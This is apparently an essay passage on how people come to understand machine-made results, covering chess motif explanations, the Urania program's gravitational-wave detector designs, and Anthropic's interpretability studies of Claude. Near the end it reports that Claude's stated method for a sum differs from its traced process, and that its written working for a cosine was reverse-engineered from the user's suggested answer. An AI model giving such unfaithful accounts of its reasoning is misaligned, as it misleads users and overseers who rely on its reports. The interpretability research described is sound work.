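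Lomasov and colleagues also tested 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. For knight outposts, advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, accuracy fell from 84 per cent in ordinary chess to 72 per cent in Chess960. They take this to mean that the network memorised patterns without learning the principle. They may be right, since the network also plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess. But they had learned the vectors from ordinary chess, and these may just fit unusual positions badly. Learning new vectors from Chess960 alone gave about the same accuracy for outposts, though this result is hard to interpret with only 40 examples of each theme.

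### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to supply the verbal explanations that the grandmasters never had. They worked with Stockfish, the strongest chess program, without looking inside it. They showed language models positions that can arise after Stockfish's best move and positions that can arise after a weaker one, and asked for a *motif*, a yes-or-no property present in the first group and absent from the second. The model had to write the motif as code so that a computer could test it on new positions, including near misses, in which play begins with the best move but a later mistake loses the advantage.

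Most of the motifs were superficial. One was that Black has a pawn on d6, which was true of the good positions and false of the bad ones but had little to do with why one side was better, and was also true of the near misses. When Press and Golubev simply asked the models for motifs, the average scores ranged from 3.1 per cent, for Anthropic's Fable 5, to 17.3 per cent. They got better results with a method they call BinProp. The model first collects motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, checking each against a database of 200,000 positions. The method then selects those that fit the move in question. Fable 5's average score rose to 29.6 per cent, the best of the eight models they tried.

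These percentages are useful for comparing one method with another, but they don't show how good the explanations are. Each motif is tested on eight good positions, eight bad positions and eight near misses, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies. Someone who tossed a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent, which is higher than any of the models' averages, even though a coin explains nothing. A real motif tends to give the same answer for boards that look alike, so it often gets all the near misses wrong and scores zero.

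Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred BinProp's in 60 per cent of 232 choices. The margin of error runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they made the same choice only 63 per cent of the time.

Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs reproduce Stockfish's internal reasoning, so the explanations may not be faithful. Any club player also knows many of the motifs, such as being ahead in material, having both bishops when the opponent doesn't, or having a dangerous pawn close to promotion. These are in the overlap between the two circles. The explanations might still help someone who hasn't noticed that a familiar idea applies to her position, but the fifteen players only judged them, and nobody tested whether reading them led to better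 moves.

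## Urania and the physicists who had to explain its detector designs

Physicists who get a strange design from a computer have an advantage over chess players who get a strange move, because they can take out a part and run a simulation to see what it was for. Even so, Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and his colleagues needed months to work out why one of their program's designs for a gravitational-wave detector was so good.

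A gravitational wave is a ripple in space-time from an event such as the collision of two black holes. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory in the United States, detects these waves by comparing the lengths of two arms that form an L, each four kilometres long. A beamsplitter, a partly reflecting mirror, sends half of a laser beam down each arm. Mirrors at the far ends send the light back, and the two beams largely cancel where they meet. A passing wave makes one arm longer and the other shorter, by less than the width of a proton, so a little extra light gets through. Noise makes this change hard to detect. Photons arrive irregularly, so the reading flickers even when no wave is passing. A stronger laser makes the flicker smaller relative to the signal, but its photons also jostle the mirrors more. Heat in the mirrors' coatings and tremors in the ground add more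 noise.

### A grid with room for millions of layouts

Adhikari's group estimates on its web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, that people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in sixty years. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters can form more than 100 million. Nobody could tune and test them all one by one, so Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, turned the choice of a layout into a matter of adjusting dials. (The journal *Physical Review X* published the paper in 2025.)

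Urania starts with a grid of cells. Most cells contain a beamsplitter with a mirror on each of its four sides, and some contain a device that treats light differently depending on its direction. Lasers can shine in from three edges of the grid, and the detector sits at the fourth. Each mirror has a setting for how much light it lets through. A mirror that lets all light through has no effect, so the program can remove parts and change one layout into another by adjusting these settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, including distances, laser power and the weight of the mirrors.

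Urania is a search program of the courier firm's second kind, not a trained network. A standard physics simulator calculates each layout's ratio of noise to signal at 100 frequencies. Urania searches for layouts that make the sum of the logarithms of these ratios as small as possible, with penalties for putting too much light through a part or onto the detector. When the team used fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania found useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies used for scoring.

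Urania keeps a pool of thousands of grids, which start with random settings. A thousand processes run in parallel. Each picks a grid, usually one of the better ones, changes it slightly at random and then adjusts all the dials in whatever direction improves the score. If the result beats the original, it replaces it. Progress came in jumps between long periods of almost no improvement. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

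The winning grids are cluttered, so Urania also simplifies them. Suppose a mirror lets 96 per cent of the light through. The program raises its transmission to the maximum, which in effect removes the mirror, and recalculates. It leaves the mirror out if the noise rises by a fifth of a per cent, but puts it back if the noise doubles. This process usually removes most of the lasers. The physicists simplified three designs further by hand. They replaced any part of the grid that carried light but hardly any signal with a single laser of the same brightness, and used one mirror where two served only to delay the light. Then they optimised what was left.

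### Fifty designs and no detector

The team looked for detector designs suited to four targets and compared them with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. To make the comparison fair, they first adjusted more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target. A design that still outperforms Voyager probably has a better layout and not just better settings, although the adjustment may have missed Voyager's best settings.

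| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

The team usually refers to the 50 designs it has published as the "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo", but the counts in its paper add up to 59. In *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Krenn told the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light that developing and running the algorithms took roughly two years.

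The table shows peak gains. Averaged over the target frequencies, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager, and the best merger design is 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up the same event from twice as far away, and so from eight times the volume of space. By this reasoning, the 2023 paper says the merger design might observe 68.7 times as many events. Adhikari's group now puts the gain in volume at about 50 times.

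All these gains are simulated, and Caltech Experimental Gravity confirms that nobody has built any of the new layouts. The comparison with Voyager also leaves out noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When the physicists calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths, so they had to optimise them again with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings than Voyager's to get its full advantage at low frequencies.

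The physicists deliberately gave up half of the merger design's sensitivity to make it easier to understand. Halving the sensitivity cuts the volume of space the detector can observe to an eighth, so the gain of 68.7 for the original design falls to about 9 for the simplified version they explained.

### Decoding the three-kilometre ring

Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how the team decoded the designs. At first the software could use thousands of parts spread over hundreds of kilometres. Adhikari called its designs "just a mess", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. Even after the team found a way to tidy them up, he said that if a student had brought him one, he would have called it ridiculous.

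After months of work, the physicists found that the program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector. Light circulated in the ring before leaving. They realised that the design probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive from the start if its builders had known. This gain is far smaller than those in the table and, like them, is an estimate.

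The ring is probably the three-kilometre "filter cavity" in the paper's general-purpose design, since the length and position match. A cavity is a space where light bounces between mirrors. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari compare how this one works to a scheme called variational readout, which they credit to a 2001 article by Jeff Kimble and four others, including the Moscow physicist Sergey Vyatchanin.

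The trick is simple once somebody has pointed it out. Let a be a random fluctuation in the brightness of the light and b a random fluctuation in its phase, which is the timing of its waves. The gravitational wave shifts the phase by s. Brighter light also pushes the mirrors further, and this shifts the phase by −K × a, where K is larger at low frequencies. The light that comes out therefore has:

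brightness = a

phase = b + s − K × a

A detector that measures only the phase picks up the noise from the mirrors. If it measures the phase plus K times the brightness, the two terms containing a cancel and leave b + s. For example, if K is 5 and a is 0.3, the mirrors shift the phase by −1.5, and adding 5 × 0.3 removes the shift. At a higher frequency, where K is only 0.5, adding 5 × 0.3 would make the noise worse. The mixture therefore has to change with frequency, and the filter cavity does this by delaying some frequencies more than others.

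The physicists tested this explanation on the simulated detector and found that fluctuations in brightness hardly reached the reading at any frequency, as the explanation requires. Urania's version also lets a little light leak from the filter cavity back into the interferometer. This makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 hertz as it would be with a sealed cavity, because the returning light acts on the mirrors like a weak spring. In the supernova design, the physicists made the mirrors infinitely heavy so that light could not move them. The peak signal became about a thousand times weaker, so most of the amplification must come from light pushing on mirrors. These experiments follow the same logic as interventions on a neural network, but they are easier to interpret because every part is a mirror or a laser with known physics.

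Most of the designs they examined also share an odd arrangement in which two weak lasers feed the arms from their far ends, whereas LIGO has one strong laser that feeds both arms through the corner. This arrangement resembles a proposal that Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, published in 1983. The idea behind the ring was not new either, and the physicists recognised both ideas only after the program had used them.

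The paper explains three designs in detail. The rest of the Zoo is partly understood, because many designs share the two-laser arrangement, but the team has not published a list of what it can and can't explain. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, many of the tricks are "still completely alien" to the researchers.

### Understanding without calculation

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) had already adopted a criterion for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise qualitatively, without exact calculation. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure,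 because the molecules will hit its walls harder.

The criterion is close to the tests of prediction and reuse. It excludes some great successes. If a computer found the best possible material for batteries, Krenn and colleagues argue, chemists would have a discovery but no understanding until they could use the underlying principle elsewhere without computing everything again. (Mathematicians are in a similar position when a computer has checked a machine-written proof that they can't follow.)

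Taken literally, the criterion is too easy to meet for Urania's designs. Adhikari had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, so the theory of light in interferometers was about as intelligible to him as to anyone, yet the design baffled him. He lacked an account of how this layout used the theory. Now that he has one, he should be able to say without a simulator that a badly tuned filter cavity would let the mirror noise back in. By that standard, the physicists understand the general-purpose design fairly well and the supernova design nearly as well. They call the merger design the least intuitive of the three.

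But the physicists explained the designs after seeing the results, which is easier than predicting them. A stricter test would be to have them write down what removing each part will do before they run the simulation. An even better test would be for someone to use the leaking filter cavity in a detector of her own.

De Regt also holds that a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the people who use it as well as on the theory itself, a point that *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses. Somebody had to know the Russian work to recognise it in a complicated arrangement of mirrors, and some designs in the Zoo may remain unexplained until a physicist who has read the relevant paper looks at them.

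### Experiments drawn as graphs

Krenn's earlier work on quantum optics suggests that how a program represents its designs also matters. By 2016, when Scientific American published *Physicists Unleash AI to Devise Unthinkable Experiments*, he had written a program at the University of Vienna that designed experiments he and his colleagues would not have thought of. One of its successors, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics* (Krenn, 2025) explains that each dot represents the path of a photon, each line represents a pair of photons that a source can send along two paths, and each line has a number called an amplitude.

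Suppose a drawing has four dots, A, B, C and D, joined by lines AB, CD, AC and BD. Each dot is a path ending in a detector, and each line is a source that can emit a pair of photons, one into each path it joins. For each detector to catch one photon, two sources must emit pairs whose lines together touch every dot exactly once, which means either AB with CD or AC with BD. The total amplitude is found by multiplying the amplitudes within each combination and adding the results. If all four amplitudes are 1, the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. If BD's amplitude is −1, the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the four detectors never register one photon each. A physicist can see this in the drawing, and can also see how to get the same effect with six paths by looking for combinations that cancel.

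Pictures of Urania's grid are hard to read. Even to draw Voyager, a detector layout they know well, in the grid, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari have to fade out the unused parts and distort the distances.

People's understanding of one machine-made design also helped produce the graphs. Krenn and colleagues write that a search turned up an experiment with much more entanglement than expected. (Photons are entangled when they share a single quantum state, however far apart they are.) The physicists worked out why, found that they could use the principle without a computer, and built it into the representation for later programs. Krenn says the new representation made searches orders of magnitude faster. This is the clearest case of reuse in his work, and nothing similar has come from Urania's designs yet.

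Some designs are hard to understand even in a readable notation. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to look for a better way to entangle photons that have never interacted. The result looked nothing like the standard experiment, which Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed in 1993, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine he was "convinced that it must be wrong". The design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used an idea from another area, interference among several photons. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and showed that it worked.

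The comparison with Urania doesn't isolate the effect of notation, because the optics experiments are also smaller and their photons don't push heavy mirrors. To measure that effect separately, someone could give physicists the same experiments as graphs and as ordinary diagrams, and time how long they take to explain them.

### Whose idea was the ring?

One might object that Urania had no idea at all and only adjusted numbers until a score improved. People built the grid, defined the score and set the limits, and the program would have rated a detector just as highly if it worked only at the frequencies being scored. On this view, the Russian physicists had the idea, and Adhikari's team had it again when they recognised what the mirrors were doing in a design that had until then been only a list of settings.

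This is right about the *principle*, since Urania has no general notion of cancelling mirror noise that it could state or apply to a microscope. The team sometimes starts a search from designs Urania found for another target, which is the nearest it comes to reuse. Krenn doesn't claim more for it. He and his colleagues distinguish computers that serve as computational microscopes, as sources of inspiration and as agents with understanding of their own, and in 2022 they knew of no example of the third. Such an agent would have to recognise the consequences of a theory and use them in a new context, or pass on its understanding to a human expert.

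But the objection doesn't show that the physicists put the idea into the design. The ring was in the list of settings, and the simulated detector was more sensitive because of it, months before anybody knew why. The physicists could have been wrong about how it worked, and the simulator would have shown it. Aephraim Steinberg, an expert on quantum optics at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people had thought about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new that the software finds is something they all failed to do. (He also thinks that AI has yet to invent a new concept.)

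Nobody requested or foresaw the ring, so it qualifies as an apparent idea of Urania's own if a better simulated detector counts as advancing the work. People had to turn it into something they could use elsewhere. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) asks whether a machine must understand something to bring new understanding to people. Urania's example suggests that it need not, if the people are experts and have months to study the result.

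### Searches designed by language models

In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (October 2026) also automated the design of the search procedure. Language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote and revised it, while a simulator scored the resulting detectors. The researchers then tested the system on eight layouts it had not been given before. Its average score was 0.204, against 0.452 for the best conventional method (lower is better). This work was also done entirely in simulation.

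In one example, a conventional method adjusted a detector's settings but kept its structure, whereas the new procedure dimmed three branches of the light path almost to nothing. Feng and colleagues call this change "physically interpretable". A physicist can see which branches are gone but would still need to work out why the detector is better without them.

The search procedure is much easier to understand than the detector. It scores 64 starting designs, keeps the four best, and adds four that differ as much as possible from those already chosen. All eight get three minutes of optimisation, the two leaders continue to 21 minutes, and one gets most of the remaining time. The optimisation steps shrink as time runs out, according to the formula 0.05 + 0.95r², where r is the fraction of time left. Halfway through, they are about 29 per cent of full size. A programmer can understand why the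 procedure works this way and use it on another problem, partly because it resembles methods programmers already know and partly because the models wrote it as a program for people to read.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn aims such as understanding and surprise into something a computer can optimise. Urania's simplification is a crude attempt at this, since it rewards designs with fewer parts. But the merger design was still hard to understand after the physicists had simplified it, so the number of parts is a poor measure of how well people will understand a design. Klimesch and Krenn argue in a talk, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, that physicists will need new interpretability tools to use computer-designed detectors.

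## Claude planning a rhyme, traced inside the network

Researchers who study language models would like to remove a model's parts one at a time, as Adhikari's team did with mirrors, but they first have to find parts worth removing. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic found parts involved in producing the last word of a two-line poem.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Planning here means that activations representing the line's last word appear before the line begins and influence the words leading up to it. It doesn't require Claude to intend anything. A language model writes one *token* at a time, and a token is a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a comma or a line break. The researchers had set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead. They expected it to start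 the second line of a couplet with no rhyme in view and pick a word that fits when it got to the end.

### A copy with readable parts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and report it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

A single neuron, one of the network's own units, often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a copy of the network out of parts that are easier to read:

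1. They train a large set of new units, called *features*, to imitate the parts of Claude that process information at each token. Training keeps two quantities small: the difference between the features' output and that of Claude's own parts, and a penalty that grows as more features become active. For Haiku they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.
2. They put the features in place of the parts they imitate. The result is the *replacement model*.
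3. They label the features by reading passages in which each one is active. A feature that responds to rabbits in many different texts gets the label "rabbit".
4. For one prompt, a program draws an *attribution graph*, with a dot for each active feature and a line for each direct influence of one feature on another.

The program calculates each influence by multiplication:

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

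A feature's activation is the sum of the influences that reach it, as long as that sum passes a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for a rhyming sound has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to both "rabbit" and "habit". A feature for carrots has an activation of 2, with a weight of 0.4 to "rabbit" and none to "habit". Then "rabbit" gets 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.3 and "habit" gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so both words are candidates, but "rabbit" has the higher activation.

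The copy misses roughly a fifth of what Haiku's original parts compute (the features' normalised error was 21.7 per cent). When the researchers study a prompt, they add the missing amounts back as "error nodes". These make the copy's output match Claude's exactly, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also leave the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, unchanged, so a graph can show that information moved but not why. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines, so a program removes the least influential ones, and people group similar features by hand.

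The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers turn a feature up or down in Claude itself and check whether the rest of the network responds as the graph predicts.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced backwards from the last word. An important part of the process took place at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected to find sound and meaning coming together at the end of the line instead.

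When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature found in another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while inserting "green" worked only at the line break, not at the other tokens they tried.

The best evidence of planning comes from the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made Claude more likely to write "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude choose a word that led up to "habit" instead. This should not have changed the middle of the line if the features were only an early guess at the ending.

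Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without the insertion Claude's second line was about the peaceful night. With "rabbit" inserted, Claude wrote that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another poem the same insertion produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself. In a verse about a bot named Claude, inserting "green" produced the line "who tried to be helpful and green". The inserted word overrode the rhyme, and apparently no later step corrected it.

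The interventions are rather extreme. To suppress a feature, the researchers typically set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which never happens when the model runs by itself. The results show that the features can control the line, but they are a less exact guide to how much the features contributed to the original line. The graph helps with this because it describes the undisturbed process.

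Most people would think of "rabbit" after reading about a carrot, so the word is not much of an idea. In the earlier cases the output surprised people, but here the process did. Anyone can explain that the word works because it rhymes and rabbits like carrots. Cohen had the opposite problem with AARON's colours.

### What the trace leaves out

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either their method missed the features in the other half or Claude doesn't always plan, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

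The researchers judged that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They warn that the published examples are successes, and that even in these the graphs capture a small fraction of what the network was doing. In the rhyme example, the graph doesn't show why the network used information stored at the line break when writing the later words, because that depends on attention, which the graphs don't explain.

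The work is also slow. A trained researcher can spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Each graph covers a single token. At that rate, a sonnet of about a hundred words would take 100 to 200 hours, even if every graph yielded a satisfying explanation.

### Asking Claude how it did it

Asking Claude how it reached an answer would be much quicker than tracing the network. Lindsey and colleagues tried asking about the sum 36 + 59, which Claude answers correctly without writing down any steps. The graph shows two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

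Interventions support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98, with the right first digit and the wrong last one. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also turned up in unexpected places, such as a list of scientific references, where Claude used it to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

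When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it explains why the answer is right, but it doesn't describe the process traced inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such examples.

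Claude's written working can also misrepresent how it reached an answer. In one test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine in its head. Its working gave the value as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this by dividing the user's answer by 5. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, which is easier, its working matched the trace but looked no more or less convincing than the working for the cosine.

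If asked how it wrote the couplet, Claude might well say that it thought of "rabbit" first, which would be true. But Claude could have learned that answer from the many poets who have described working that way, and it might give the same answer just as readily about a poem it had not planned.

### Injected thoughts

To show that a model has access to its own workings, researchers have to change those workings and see whether the model's report changes too. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude that he might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he then added the concept vector for a word such as "bread".

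Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. At the most effective layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time, and most other settings did worse. The model had to report the injection before writing anything related to the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models raised a false alarm, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Some unreleased versions, trained to refuse fewer requests, raised false alarms often.

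In this experiment, a yes from Opus 4.1 was good evidence that a thought had been injected, but a no was very weak evidence against it. The details it added are doubtful even when it was right. In one trial it described an injected thought as standing out unnaturally, and Lindsey thinks it may have made this up. The question also helped Claude a good deal. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 injections produced an answer that suggested introspection.

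Another of his experiments tested whether Claude can recognise its own ideas. He showed it a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for having thought of it. The experiment shows that Claude consults its earlier activations when it judges what it intended. This is a limited kind of self-knowledge, and someone who tampers with those activations can make Claude claim a word it never chose.

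Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open-source models. These models could often detect that something was wrong but not say what it was, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". One of Anthropic's unreleased versions had favoured the same word in its false alarms. This suggests that noticing an injection and identifying it are separate abilities, and that a model can correctly report an injection while making up its content.

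### The J-space

If Claude can report some of its workings and not others, which ones can it report? In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that it is ready to put into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a tiny change in each activation would affect the model's tendency to write that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effects over a thousand texts. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, so the tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens:

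J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

A further multiplication converts the final activations into scores for tokens, which gives one vector per token.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Raising the first by 1 raises the score for "fight" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, an average of 2. Raising the second by 1 changes the score by 1 in the first text and by −1 in the other, an average of 0. These averages form the vector for "fight", (2, 0). If the activations at some point in a new text are 4 and 5, "fight" scores 2 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 8. Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text and leaves a general tendency to produce the word.

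The *J-space* consists of the activation patterns one can make by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network computes lies outside it.

The researchers intervene by swapping the strengths of two words. If "fight" has a strength of 6 and "light" a strength of 1, they change them to 1 and 6 and leave everything else as it was. They tried this on a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". Before the swap, the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After the swap, the last two words became "morning light". As with "rabbit", the swap also changed a word before the rhyme.

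The J-space also contains reasoning steps that Claude doesn't write down. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider", although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude answered 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

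The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on Claude's words, so its influence on what Claude says is unsurprising, but the definition didn't guarantee that silent reasoning would depend on it. To check, they made vectors for the unspoken steps by a different method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from getting back into the J-space. This is strong evidence that silent reasoning on such questions depends mostly on the small part inside the J-space.

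Other tasks hardly use the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" there. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the whole J-space, Claude still "interacted normally" but lost its more advanced abilities.

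An experiment with line lengths is more troubling for anyone hoping to learn about the process by asking Claude. Claude can continue a text so that its lines break at roughly the same width as before. The J-space contained no numbers while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered 46. When they replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, Claude answered 65, but its line breaks did not move. So even an accurate answer may describe information that was not in the J-space until somebody asked for it.

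The J-lens can detect only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Global workspace theory proposes that many specialised processes in the brain share a small store whose contents are available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has many of the same functions but only some of the structure, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

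### Planned rhymes in other models

The soldier couplet partly replicates the rabbit one, since it used a newer model and a different tool. But both come from Anthropic researchers studying the company's own models. Outsiders can test the tools on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the J-lens.

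Two studies have looked for planned rhymes in open models. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Jim Maar and colleagues used a simpler method, adding a vector at the end of the first line to change the rhyme. In many models, including some with only about a billion weights, the vector also changed words leading up to the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen were more cautious, finding that the Qwen-3 models often settled on a rhyme in advance but that even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

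The two results are compatible, because a model can have a rhyme ready early without doing much to prepare for it. Models from several developers do this, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Claude or of Anthropic's tools. It is less clear how often a model builds the whole line around the rhyme, as Claude did with "rabbit".

### Several explanations for one behaviour

A more basic objection is that, even if every experiment replicates, the standard methods of interpretability may not lead to a single explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by training tiny networks on logic problems, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation, which is impossible with Claude.

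They found many explanations that passed. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and each part could be interpreted in more than one way. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the activations, several fitted, even though their criterion included interventions. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would single out one value for it. By analogy, these explanations were not identifiable. Since a network with a handful of neurons has many acceptable explanations, Claude probably has more than one too.

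Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a larger network, a small language model given the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. One kind of replacement model produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. The kind they prefer, in which a feature can act on all later layers at once, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but the researchers admit that it hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original model does this too, they say, the shorter version is unfaithful to it.

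One reply, which Méloux and colleagues consider themselves, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. By a pragmatic standard, it may be enough that an explanation lets people predict and deliberately change what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues take a similar line when they treat an intervention's effect on Claude's actual output as the most important test and compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it.

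This reply seems sufficient for the main claim, that the planned word shapes the line. That is a claim about cause and effect, and the researchers tested it by changing the word and reading the line that resulted. Rival accounts of the details would have to fit that result. The reply is weaker for the rest of the graph, which is a claim about the steps the network takes to produce the line.

The choice between rival explanations also matters when predicting new cases. For example, Claude might take its rhyme from the end of the previous line, or from whichever line the new one has to rhyme with. In a couplet these are the same line, so experiments on couplets can't distinguish the two explanations. In a four-line verse where the third line rhymes with the first, they lead to different predictions. Researchers who judge explanations by prediction therefore have to test them on poems unlike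 those they started with.

### What a poet could use

Only researchers with access to a model's weights can do all this. A poet who uses Claude has to infer what it was trying to do from its replies. With some open models she could learn a little more, because the website Neuronpedia shows J-lens results for them. At the line break, she might see "habit" next to "rabbit" and learn which words were candidates for the rhyme. Llano and colleagues wanted creative programs to expose their process in this way. But if she only wants alternatives, she can get a longer list by asking for ten rhymes for "grab it".

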